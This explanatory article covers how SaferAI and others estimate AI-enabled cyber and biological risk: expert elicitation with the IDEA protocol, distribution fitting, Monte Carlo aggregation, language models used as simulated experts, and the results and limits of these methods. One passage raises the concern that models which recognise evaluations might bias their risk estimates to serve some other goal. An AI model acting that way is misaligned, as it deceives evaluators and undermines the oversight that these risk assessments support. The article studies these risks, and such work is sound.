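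**Investigate.** Each expert studies the risk model alone and sends in a first set of estimates with written reasons.

In the discussion step, the organisers compile the estimates, look for the largest disagreements and bring the experts together to talk about them. Hemming and colleagues say explicitly that the group shouldn't try to reach a consensus. The discussion is meant to share evidence, test people's reasoning and find out whether they have understood the question differently.

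**Estimate.** Each expert receives a summary of the discussion and privately submits a second set of estimates, which may be the same as the first.

**Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

For every item, in both rounds, an expert gives four answers in this order:

1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the first two.

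Experts are asked for the lowest plausible value first to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one thinks of. An expert who started with a best guess of 40% might add and subtract a little to get a range, but starting with the lowest value requires thinking of reasons the attack might fail. Asking for "plausible" values discourages experts from giving useless limits such as 0% and 100%.

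The fourth answer addresses overconfidence. People asked for a range they are 90% sure of tend to make it too narrow. They do this less when they choose a range first and then say how confident they are in it. The lowest confidence allowed is 50% because an expert who was only 30% confident would be saying that the truth probably lay outside her range, which is rarely what people mean.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the method on questions whose answers they could later check. They divided 76 participants into eight groups and asked for 14 forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a destructive starfish at one reef. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and estimates improved from the first round to the second. This is good evidence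 for the protocol, but the participants forecast quantities that scientists already measured regularly. SaferAI's experts judge hypothetical AI systems, and nobody will observe most of the quantities they estimate.

SaferAI also shares background information earlier than the guide recommends. Hemming and colleagues advise holding it back until after the first round, because people anchor even on irrelevant figures. SaferAI provides base rates, incident reports and the baseline estimate at the start. An expert can hardly estimate how much AI changes a success rate without knowing what the rate was before, but a wrong baseline will probably pull all the experts' answers in the same direction.

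### Turning four answers into a distribution

An expert gives only a few numbers, but the simulation needs a full distribution that shows how likely she considers every possible value. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. Its height at a probability *x* is proportional to *x*^(α−1) × (1−*x*)^(β−1). A computer adjusts α and β until the curve matches the expert's best guess and range as closely as possible.

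Quantities such as the number of attacks have no natural upper limit, so for these they use the PERT distribution. It is a Beta curve stretched between a minimum *a* and a maximum *b*, with its peak at *m*, and its mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6.

In an invented example, an expert expects a criminal group to attempt 10 to 60 attacks a year, with a best guess of 20. If she is completely sure of the range, *a* is 10, *b* is 60, and the mean is (10 + 80 + 60) / 6 = 25. The mean is higher than her best guess because the range extends further above that guess than below it.

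If she is only 80% sure, the curve has to extend beyond her range. Assuming the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two ends, the best fit has a minimum of about 2 and a maximum of about 115. Her doubt about the range raises the mean number of attacks by almost a third, to about 33, even though her best guess hasn't changed.

Hemming and colleagues say in their guide that the standard protocol was not designed for this step, which produces a probability distribution. The protocol also doesn't define whether a best guess is a mean, a median or a mode (the single most likely value). Murray and colleagues treat it as the mode, citing research that experts tend to report this value. The choice matters when a range is lopsided. If the expert had meant 20 as her mean, the calculation above would have overstated her estimate by a quarter, even when she was sure of her range. Hemming and colleagues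 recommend explaining such assumptions to the experts before and during the exercise.

### A small example, with invented answers

Consider a simplified ransomware scenario in which criminals must break into a company and then encrypt its files. Two experts have given estimates for an AI system that can solve the third of five benchmark tasks. After fitting, their distributions have these means, all of them invented:

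| Factor | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 | 4 |
| Attacks per group per year | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of breaking in | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of encrypting the files, once inside | 40% | 10% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $3.2 million | $200,000 |

The experts agree that there will be 100 attacks a year. Expert A expects 16 of them to succeed and Expert B expects one.

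A Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' views. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. One run might pick Expert A and draw 31 attacks per group and success rates of 46% and 35%, which gives about $4 million if the other factors stay at their means. The next might pick Expert B and draw 18 attacks and rates of 8% and 12%, which gives about $138,000. After thousands of runs, the average approaches $1.7 million, halfway between the two experts' totals.

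Each run uses only one expert because a person's estimates for different steps tend to be related. Someone who thinks AI helps attackers a lot in breaking in will often think it helps them a lot later too. If the computer picked an expert separately for each factor, it would often combine A's estimate for the first step with B's very different estimate for the second, a view that neither of them holds. On average, each step would then succeed 25% of the time and both would succeed 6.25% of the time, so the expected damage would fall to $1.25 million.

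The average also hides the experts' disagreement about whether AI matters. About half of the runs cluster around Expert B's low figure and the rest scatter around Expert A's much higher one, with few near the average of $1.7 million. If Expert B's figures are the same as the baseline, B thinks this AI system adds nothing to the risk, while A thinks it multiplies the damage by 16.

To get the whole curve, the analysts repeat the simulation for the other capability levels. With two benchmarks, they get a surface instead of a curve, because the risk depends on both scores.

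Two simplifications can make the risk estimate too low. First, the distributions describe uncertainty about averages, such as the average damage per attack, but not variation between individual attacks. If a few rare attacks cause most of the damage, Murray and colleagues expect the method to underestimate the risk, and they recommend modeling such extreme cases separately. Second, the simulation draws each of an expert's factors independently, so runs with a high success rate don't tend to have more attacks. In reality, criminals would probably attack more often if attacking became more profitable.

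### The first trial: one benchmark and one step

Murray and colleagues tried the basic question in their pilot study of March 2025, before they had built the full procedure. In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to an S&P 500 company, installs malware and steals data or money. The experts estimated only one factor, the chance that a group that had already gained access would successfully develop and deploy the malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI.

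The trial was a two-hour online workshop. The organisers split the experts into two groups, A and B, which received the same material and held separate discussions. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read a description and enter a probability, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half minutes to revise. They gave a single figure each time, whereas SaferAI later asked for a range and confidence as well.

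Of the 20 people invited, 11 accepted, but two of these couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour. The published answers for the three hardest tasks come from five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. The averages below use the revised estimates.

| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
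| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 123 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 330 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%. They concluded that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

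The second range is so wide mainly because the groups disagreed about how much an AI system that can solve the puzzles would help criminals. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a system that could solve such hard puzzles would help them greatly. Group B thought that puzzles are neat, isolated problems, whereas making working malware means dealing with many messy ones at once. They also doubted that many criminals would know how to use the system well. Murray and colleagues point out that more puzzles wouldn't settle this disagreement. Researchers would need tests closer to what attackers actually do.

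Discussion helped clear up some misunderstandings. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after the group talked. But discussion may also have made people within each group think alike. By the last task, everyone in Group B gave 38%, while everyone in Group A gave 70% or 75%. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to focus less on how hard the task was and more on whether it resembled a real network. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have seen close agreement and might have trusted the result too much.

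The answers also cast some doubt on the ranking of tasks. The three members of Group A who answered every question gave a lower average estimate for Unbreakable than for Network Tools, although human teams took about three times as long to solve Unbreakable. One of them said that Unbreakable seemed more tedious than creative, and that a model able to solve Network Tools would be more useful to someone making malware. Other participants said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had made them feel they should raise their estimate with each task.

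Participants asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve a task consistently or only once. SaferAI's later procedure addresses the last question with the nine-out-of-ten rule. It also describes attackers and targets in more detail and gives experts much longer to think.

### The December 2025 panel

Murray and colleagues asked the panel in their cyber study to estimate a whole risk model instead of a single step. They chose the scenario in which a mid-level criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware, encrypting its files and threatening to publish stolen data. They approached 43 experts with a record in cybersecurity or in similar studies, and nine took part. Murray and colleagues call this a convenience sample, meaning that they recruited whoever was available and didn't try to represent the whole profession.

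The experts had to estimate ten factors in the scenario, each at five levels of AI capability. Each estimate required four answers, so every expert had to supply 200 numbers per round, along with written reasons. The IDEA guide recommends no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work, and its suggested two-to-six-week schedule assumes at most 30 questions overall. SaferAI tried to prevent fatigue by letting the experts work in their own time.

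Between the rounds, the experts met online to compare their estimates and reasons. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion to probe the experts' reasoning, since someone who knows a lot about ransomware may have little practice expressing that knowledge as a probability. The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities.

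In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's 2026 account of the project, one reader disputed the choice to ask experts so many narrow questions. The reader suggested describing an AI model to the experts in full and asking them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. The experts could then allow for things the risk model leaves out, such as defenders spending more on security as losses grow. The reader also argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, the procedure merely hides their disagreement inside a risk model that the organisers designed.

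SaferAI replied that participants found narrow questions easier to think about, and that experts who were asked only for a total might each imagine a different attack. A total also wouldn't show which step the risk comes from, so defenders couldn't use it to decide what to protect. SaferAI cited older research in favour of breaking questions up, but conceded that this research might not apply here and that multiplying the answers could cancel any gain in accuracy.

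The reader's point about hidden disagreement is strong because the experts have no say in how the factors combine. Researchers could test both sides' claims by asking the same panel to estimate the factors and the total, then comparing the results. SaferAI would like to do this but says it has lacked the time and the money to pay the experts.

### Why SaferAI tried simulated experts

According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the single ransomware scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. At that rate, panels for all nine of SaferAI's cyberattack scenarios would cost $90,000 and, if run one after another, take well over a year. That would cover only one domain, and people with the right mix of expertise are scarce. Other industries have undertaken much larger efforts. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) cites a risk assessment of five US nuclear plants that involved several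 hundred experts over several years.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI therefore relied on simulated experts, which are language models prompted to answer as a particular specialist would. Murray and colleagues used five detailed profiles, most of them close to cybersecurity, and ran them all on Claude Sonnet 4.5. One profile is a red team leader who has worked for Fortune 500 companies, has a practical outlook and emphasizes stealth. An earlier study of safety arguments had used 50 brief profiles from many disciplines, but that would have been too slow and costly for the thousands of estimates SaferAI needed.

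The prompting has two stages. In the first, the model analyses the benchmark task without estimating any risk. It breaks the task into steps and lists the skills required. It also describes what else a system that could solve the task could probably do, and the simplest problems that the system would still fail to solve. This stage is necessary because many benchmarks describe a task in only a sentence or a paragraph.

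In the second stage, the model receives that analysis together with the attacker, the target, the attack step and the baseline. It works out the lowest and highest plausible success rates, weighs the arguments and makes an estimate, which it must then check in several ways. If the baseline is 20% and the estimate is 50%, for instance, it must consider whether success could plausibly become 2.5 times as likely, and whether a rise of 30 percentage points fits the system's abilities. Finally, it gives an estimate, a range, its confidence in the range and a short explanation. The instructions also include a warning that the model has been overconfident in the past and shouldn't just choose round numbers.

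The simulated experts give a range before their estimate, as in the IDEA protocol, but they don't hold a discussion. Murray and colleagues tried a second round, found that it made little difference to the quality of the estimates, and dropped it. A human cybersecurity expert then checked all the estimates of AI's effect for implausible ones.

Lorenz and Fritz built a version that is closer to a traditional Delphi study. They also use five profiles, but keep the second round and use another language model as the facilitator. Each simulated expert has a record of its earlier answers. Lorenz and Fritz used this setup to repeat both of SaferAI's human studies, the March pilot and the December panel. Fritz also co-authored SaferAI's cyber study, so the two projects are not entirely separate.

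Simulated experts make it practical to repeat a study, though how closely they match human experts is a separate question. Analysts can remove a piece of evidence, change an assumption or reword a question, then run the panel again. When Lorenz and Fritz compared their results with the human panel's, they traced one persistent gap to a ransomware question that could be read in two ways, so they clarified the wording and reran it. Doing this with nine human experts would have meant asking busy people for another round of estimates.

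## How reliable are the numbers?

In their December 2025 cyber study, Murray and colleagues published estimates for all nine attack scenarios but advised readers not to base decisions on the exact figures. They think the figures are more useful for comparisons, such as which step of an attack defenders should protect first. Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, so most of the results depend on simulated experts.

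### What the cyber study found

The attackers range from a lone amateur to the best hacking unit of a leading state. Murray and colleagues placed them on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation. For each scenario, they estimated the yearly damage without AI, with the AI of October 2025, and with a "saturated" AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks, which no system could do at the time.

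| Attack | Attacker (RAND level) | Target | Risk with the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud through phishing | Lone amateur (1) | Small companies, regional banks | Up, by the most |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three criminals (2) | Clinics, law firms, schools | Up |
| Phishing to steal and sell passwords | One to three criminals (2) | Small companies | Up |
| Flooding a service with traffic | Crime syndicate (3) | Banks, retailers, telecoms | Up |
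| Ransomware | Crime syndicate (3) | Small companies | Up |
| Ransomware | Crime syndicate (3) | Large companies | Down |
| Power cut | Leading cyber institution (4) | Regional electricity company | Up |
| Power cut | Leading cyber institution (4) | Electricity company serving several states | Up |
| Espionage | Top state unit (5) | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Down |

The estimated risk rose in seven scenarios with 2025 AI systems, and was significantly higher again with a system able to saturate the benchmarks. With 2025 systems, the estimate rose most for invoice fraud, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped people research victims and write convincing personal emails. Beyond that, Murray and colleagues found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the benefit from AI. In the scenario with the larger electricity company, the simulated experts thought that 2025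 systems could not help much with sophisticated break-ins, but that a system that saturated the benchmarks probably could.

The ransomware attack on a small company is the easiest to follow in numbers. For the baseline, the analysts assumed ten criminal groups making 200 attacks a year each. They gave an attack a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running malicious code, 70% of gaining higher privileges (more control over the computers they have entered), 65% of spreading through the network and 80% of encrypting the files. These five steps multiply to about 11%, and the remaining steps lower the chance of success to 6.4%. With damage of about $0.8 million per successful attack, the total is

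10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

Some of these inputs are rough. The analysts found recent figures for the average ransom paid by companies of all sizes that ranged from about $550,000 to $2.73 million. They settled on $550,000 for small companies and assumed that 30% of victims pay. As a check, they scaled the criminals' income up to the whole ransomware business and got $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported for 2024. But this check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage in this scenario. The rest is the cost of recovery.

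The simulated experts gave the following estimates for the same scenario. The middle figure in each cell is the most likely value, and the outer two are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulation's results.

| | AI of October 2025 | Saturated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 / 12 / 58 | 5 / 18 / 64 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 / 215 / 588 | 72 / 250 / 712 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.4% / 1.6% / 15% | 1.3% / 4.4% / 18% |
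| Damage per year | $9m / $103m / $1.7bn | $30m / $196m / $2.9bn |

The most likely damage roughly doubles between the two levels of AI, but the highest figure for 2025 is already about 200 times the lowest, and the two ranges mostly overlap. The $103 million also can't be compared directly with the baseline of $102 million to show that AI adds nothing, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution with a much higher average.

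### Why two of the estimates fell

Responses from the simulated experts suggested that current AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers in espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies. Another cause Murray and colleagues found is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the best guess goes up.

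Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline for a group's yearly attacks runs from 5 to 175, with a best guess of 20. The PERT formula gives a mean of (5 + 80 + 175) / 6, or about 43. A simulated expert's estimate, reflecting a slight benefit from AI, then has a best guess of 22 and a range from 10 to 40. The new mean is (10 + 88 + 40) / 6 = 23. The best guess has risen by 10%, but the mean has almost halved.

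The same thing happened to individual factors in three of the seven scenarios where the total rose, but increases elsewhere outweighed it. The count of seven out of nine therefore depends partly on how wide a range a language model happened to give, and correcting the problem would probably raise the estimates.

### What drives the increases

To divide the credit for an increase among the four main factors, Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method for sharing out a joint result fairly. Because their factors multiply, the method reduces to comparing logarithms. If *B* is a factor's baseline mean and *U* its mean with AI, its share of the change is

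log(*U*/*B*) ÷ the sum of |log(*U*/*B*)| over all the factors.

For example, if AI doubles the number of groups, quadruples the chance of success and changes nothing else, the chance of success accounts for two-thirds of the increase in risk on a log scale, since log 4 is twice log 2.

No single factor was the largest contributor in all nine scenarios. The number of attacks per group never was, because the simulated experts expected criminals to hold back for fear of detection and for lack of infrastructure. Among the attack steps, AI helps most with getting in, running malicious code, and causing the final damage, according to the study's summary. The detailed results add gaining privileges and spreading through the network. The effect on even these steps varies a lot between scenarios. In some, AI apparently lowered the chance of getting in, which may again be the effect of narrow ranges.

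*Quantitative AI risk assessment* reports a clearer pattern in the human panel's estimates for small-company ransomware. Most of the improvement in attackers' chances with 2025 AI came from gaining privileges, and very little from spreading through the network. Spreading, the easier of the two steps without AI, therefore became the harder one. At saturation, the improvement was more evenly distributed. A defender might reasonably conclude that dividing up the network was becoming more valuable.

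But the choice of benchmark may have produced part of this pattern. Murray and colleagues tied the privileges step to BountyBench and the spreading step to Cybench, though they admit that neither benchmark fits the latter well. The experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks overall, perhaps because these tasks are more realistic or because the ones chosen covered a wider range of difficulty. If they had used BountyBench for both steps, the steps might have differed less.

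Real AI systems were also hard to place on the benchmarks. The best published BountyBench result came from an OpenAI coding agent that had found five of the flaws, which the analysts ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. They added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many tasks they could include, starting from the easiest, before the ranks added up to more than 113. The first fourteen ranks add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the fourteen easiest tasks. It had actually solved two of those fourteen and three much harder ones, so it did not match the system experts had been asked to imagine, which solves everything up to some level and little beyond it. The result was also out of date by October 2025, so Murray and colleagues think they probably underestimated the AI of the time.

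SaferAI defends publishing rough numbers with an example from nuclear power. In 1975 the US regulator published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and the regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on, and such events later led to the Three Mile Island accident. This suggests that a ranking of risks can be right even when the totals are wrong. That could be true here only if the ranking of attack steps stayed the same under a different benchmark, which nobody has yet reported testing.

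### How the human experts behaved

An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less sure of it. To test whether the nine experts on their panel were less sure in such cases, Murray and colleagues compared the width of each expert's ranges with the distance between the expert's best guesses and the group's average. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the widest ranges always go with the most unusual guesses and 0 if there is no relation. The experts' correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts evidently gave wider ranges when their guesses were unusual, while others were about as sure of those guesses as of their ordinary ones.

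All nine experts could pass this test of coherence and still be wrong. The test also assumes that they had the same information, so it would penalize an outlier whose confidence was justified by something the others didn't know.

The experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of criminals, than about probabilities, and only the disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. This is partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far apart two experts can be when both think AI makes a step much easier. Quantities have no such limit, so one expert can expect twice as many criminals and another ten times as many. Disagreement about quantities also affects the total most, because the quantities multiply the whole result.

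The experts behind the numbers disagreed with one another. On the number of attackers, some argued that what keeps newcomers out of ransomware is a lack of reputation and money, not a lack of technical skill. LockBit, a well-known ransomware operation, had asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought AI would let people work alone with old, publicly available ransomware code. On extortion, the panel was especially divided over whether an AI good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. Earlier models tended to be good at both or neither, but some experts thought newer training methods had weakened this link.

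A few answers suggest tiredness or misunderstanding. One expert gave a value with AI that was three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for one factor at every level of AI capability. Some mistakes were to be expected with 200 numbers to supply in each round. In a panel of nine, each person's answers make up 11% of the simulation.

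### How close the simulated experts came

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together. For example, if the simulated experts put the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage per attack each at half the human figure, their total would be an eighth of the human total, even if they agreed on every probability. In the actual comparison, the gap in total risk could exceed a factor of ten.

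The human estimates also had a much longer upper tail. A minority of very high results pulled their average above the middle half of the distribution. This tail grew as the imagined AI became more capable, as one would expect when people are asked about systems they have never seen. The simulated experts' uncertainty, by contrast, was about the same at all three capability levels, and lowest for the AI of 2025.

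The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. The humans were divided on extortion, but the simulated experts agreed almost completely that payment depends on the victim's finances, backups and insurance, so a more capable AI changes little. They may be right, but all five were the same language model with different job descriptions, and Murray and colleagues accept that the agreement may only reflect a lack of variety.

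The simulated experts sometimes estimated less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task than from one that could solve only an easier task. This is inconsistent, because the instructions specified that the first AI could solve the easier task too. The simulated experts may have been judging how relevant the task was to the attack step, or they may have judged difficulty more accurately than the analysts who ranked the tasks. The humans' estimates rose more steadily with task difficulty, perhaps because they saw all the tasks side by side and felt that their estimates should increase.

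Before relying on the simulated experts, SaferAI ran several tests, which Murray and colleagues describe in their methodology paper. The model could infer a Cybench task's difficulty from its description. Its estimates generally rose with AI capability, and moved in sensible directions when the analysts made the attacker stronger or the target better defended. Estimates based on the same AI systems' results on each of the two benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The model's estimates were close to those of one of the pilot study's two groups of human experts, but not to those of the other.

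These tests show that the simulated experts are consistent and respond to the right things, but not that their estimates are accurate. Estimates that were all too low by a similar amount would pass similar tests. If the human panel's estimates of quantities are closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios are too low, which Murray and colleagues say is possible. But the humans may equally have overestimated what solving hacking puzzles implies. The simulated experts were especially sceptical on this point because Cybench consists entirely of such puzzles.

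### Objections from the 2026 workshop

Experts at a workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 shared SaferAI's interest in simulated experts, since human experts are scarce and expensive. They were encouraged by recent work in which simulated estimates correlated strongly with human ones or with known answers. But a strong correlation doesn't show that the estimates are close, since simulated estimates that were always a tenth of the human ones would correlate with them perfectly.

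Several of their objections concern accuracy. Nobody has compared simulated estimates of AI risk with the truth, because nobody knows the truth, and human groups disagree too much to serve as a fixed standard. The workshop paper also cites research on using language models to supply starting estimates for statistical models. Capstick and colleagues had some success, but on structured problems such as clinical classification, which are much less ambiguous than the steps of a future attack. Selby and colleagues found that models favoured situations that are common in their training data and that different models gave inconsistent answers. SaferAI used a single model for its simulated panel, so its results can't show how much the answers would change with another. Jackson and colleagues therefore prioritise comparing models over comparing prompts.

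Another objection is that using a language model to judge the danger of language models is circular, because the judge would share the training and perhaps the blind spots of the systems being judged. As models become better at recognising evaluations, their answers might also be biased in ways that serve some other goal. This is less of a worry for a single factor that a human reviews than for thousands of estimates that feed directly into a release decision. Jackson and colleagues don't think the problem rules out simulated experts, but they want human oversight and other methods used alongside them.

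They also raise the political difficulty that policymakers may trust a human panel more than a language model even if the model forecasts better. Jackson and colleagues accept that models may already match or beat people at some forecasting tasks. But researchers usually establish this with questions that get a definite answer within months, such as who will win an election. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares people and AI systems in this way, has not covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. A good record on such short-term questions is a reason to take a model's estimates seriously, but it is weak evidence that the model can estimate how many criminal groups would take up ransomware if they had better software.

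### A second domain: biological weapons

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, used a different method to study AI-enabled biological weapons. In its July 2025 survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how this chance would change if language models reached certain capabilities, or if developers and governments took certain precautions.

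The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. The figure rose to 1.5% if models had several specified capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Since each such epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the increase corresponds to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year.

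Like SaferAI's approach, the survey ties a risk to a test result, so a developer can look up the estimate when a model passes the test. But the experts estimated the total risk directly, without having to estimate how many people would try, how often they would obtain a pathogen or how likely it was to spread. Two experts who both answered 1% may therefore have had quite different attacks in mind. Righetti and Halstead took an approach between these two. According to Murray and colleagues' methodology paper, they estimated how the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would change if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza.

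Estimates of rare events are very hard to check. Murray and colleagues note that the absence of biological attacks in recent years sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. If the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack is 0.3%, the chance of at least one in a decade is about 3%. At 1.5% a year, it is about 14%. A decade without one is therefore the most likely outcome under both estimates, and even fifty years without one would have a 47% chance under the higher estimate. Cyberattacks are far more common, so mistakes in estimating them should show up sooner.

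### Is it better to ask for the total?

The biological panel asked for the total, which is roughly what the critical reader of *Quantitative AI risk assessment* wanted SaferAI to do. The reader gave several examples of what a detailed risk model leaves out. Governments might intervene once losses became very large. Defenders might use the same AI to find flaws in their own software, though companies might then struggle to install all the patches in time.

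Splitting an argument into many premises may also lead to estimates that are too low, a concern sometimes called the "multi-stage fallacy". This happens if people don't fully take into account that the earlier steps have already succeeded. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes this concern in its account of an exercise in which superforecasters estimated the separate premises of an argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The organisers added a question about it to their final survey.

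An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose half of all criminal groups are skilled and complete each step of an attack 80% of the time, while the other half do so 20% of the time. An expert who gives the average, 50%, for each of five steps implies that about 3% of attacks succeed. But the skilled groups succeed in 33% of their attacks (0.8 to the fifth power) and the others almost never do, so the true figure is about 16%. The expert's answers should have risen from step to step, because the groups that get past the early steps are mostly the skilled ones.

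SaferAI's procedure offers some protection against this because experts estimate each probability on the condition that the previous step has succeeded. An expert who thinks carefully about which groups would have got that far will give the right answers, but it is unknown whether the panel did so. In any case, errors in the same direction accumulate. If an expert's answers to nine steps are each 10% too low, their product is about 60% too low. The best counterargument is that independent errors partly cancel out.

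The older research that SaferAI cites for breaking questions up is three studies from 1988, 1994 and 1996, which it takes from *Uncertain Judgements*, a standard textbook on eliciting probabilities. SaferAI also concedes that if experts who are asked for a total each imagine a slightly different attack, averaging their answers might cover more possibilities than a single agreed scenario does. It had no good answer to this and has not tested it.

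SaferAI also argues that a total can't show where the risk comes from, which is a reason to ask about the steps as well as the total. If SaferAI manages to collect both, it wants to use the totals to correct the detailed risk models. Until someone does this, the evidence doesn't favour either method on accuracy.

### Assumptions that raise or lower the result

Murray and colleagues make several simplifications that would distort the estimates even if every expert answered perfectly.

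| Simplification | Likely effect on the estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Attackers can use all of the AI's dangerous abilities | Too high if safeguards work |
| Defenders do not improve their defences | Too high if they do |
| Criminals do not attack more when attacks pay better | Too low |
| Routes to success outside the risk model have zero probability | Too low |
| Extreme losses get no separate treatment | Too low |
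| Each step either succeeds or fails completely | Unclear |

The treatment of extreme losses could matter most. In the ransomware baseline, about 128 attacks succeed each year at an average cost of $0.8 million. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 got out of control and caused $10 billion in damage. This would happen about once in 78 years, so most experts would never have seen a case. Yet it would add $1 million to the average cost of a successful attack and raise the yearly total from $102 million to about $230 million. People find it hard to include such events in a best guess and a range. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed some limit, which can't be worked out from the average alone.

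The assumption that the factors are independent is also hard to defend. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at writing malware will probably be good at hiding it too. SaferAI could represent such links explicitly, but experts would have to estimate each one, and the number of possible links between pairs rises from 10 with five factors to 45 with ten. An expert who already has to supply 200 numbers is unlikely to estimate another 45 well, so a more realistic risk model could be less accurate. Some workshop participants preferred simpler risk models for this reason.

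The estimates may also leave out some of the help AI gives attackers. In several scenarios the analysts give preparation, such as researching victims and building tools, a 100% chance of success, since an attack that fails at this stage never takes place. AI is likely to improve the quality of the preparation, but the estimates include this benefit only if the experts remember to raise the chances of later steps, as they are supposed to.

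The workshop suggested treating current risk models as lower bounds. This makes sense because the models leave things out, including scenarios that nobody has modeled. An individual estimate isn't necessarily a lower bound, though, because the actual damage in a scenario could be less than SaferAI calculated if safeguards hold or defenders adapt quickly.

### Can events prove the estimates wrong?

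Murray and colleagues argue in the methodology paper that one advantage of numerical predictions is that evidence can contradict them. If a risk model predicts that damages will rise tenfold and real-world losses don't change, that is substantial evidence against the model, and the analysts should review their estimates. A prediction of "significantly" more damage could be consistent with almost any outcome. But SaferAI had not yet compared its predictions with incident records when it published *Quantitative AI risk assessment* in 2026.

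Ordinary year-to-year variation in ransom payments makes the comparison harder. Chainalysis reported that payments worldwide fell by more than a third in 2024. In surveys by Sophos, a security company, the average payment rose to 2.6 times its earlier level in one year and halved in a later one. The simulated experts expected about a doubling for small-company ransomware between the AI of 2025 and saturation, which might not stand out from these swings, though a tenfold rise would.

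SaferAI could explain flat losses without giving up its estimates, because the estimates describe what would happen if attackers had full use of an AI and defenders didn't adapt. Losses might stay flat because the experts were wrong about AI, but also because safeguards worked, criminals were slow to adopt the technology, or companies improved their security. To tell these explanations apart, analysts would need to know how attackers actually used AI, and Jackson and colleagues note that the usual databases of software flaws and attacks rarely record this. Analysts are also losing their baseline, because once most criminals use AI for something, nobody can observe how they would do without it.

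The benchmarks are a more immediate problem. SaferAI chose Cybench and BountyBench partly because AI systems were far from solving them. But OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55% of the 37 tasks on which Anthropic tested it. Once a model solves every task, a later model that is far better at hacking gets the same score and therefore the same estimated risk. The reader who criticised SaferAI's method made this point about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The reader thought its benchmark scores were a poor guide to the damage it might do.

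SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of its approach. It is adding other evidence, including records of real incidents and results from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing complete attacks. Experts, human or simulated, will have to make new estimates of how each kind of evidence relates to the factors in the risk model.

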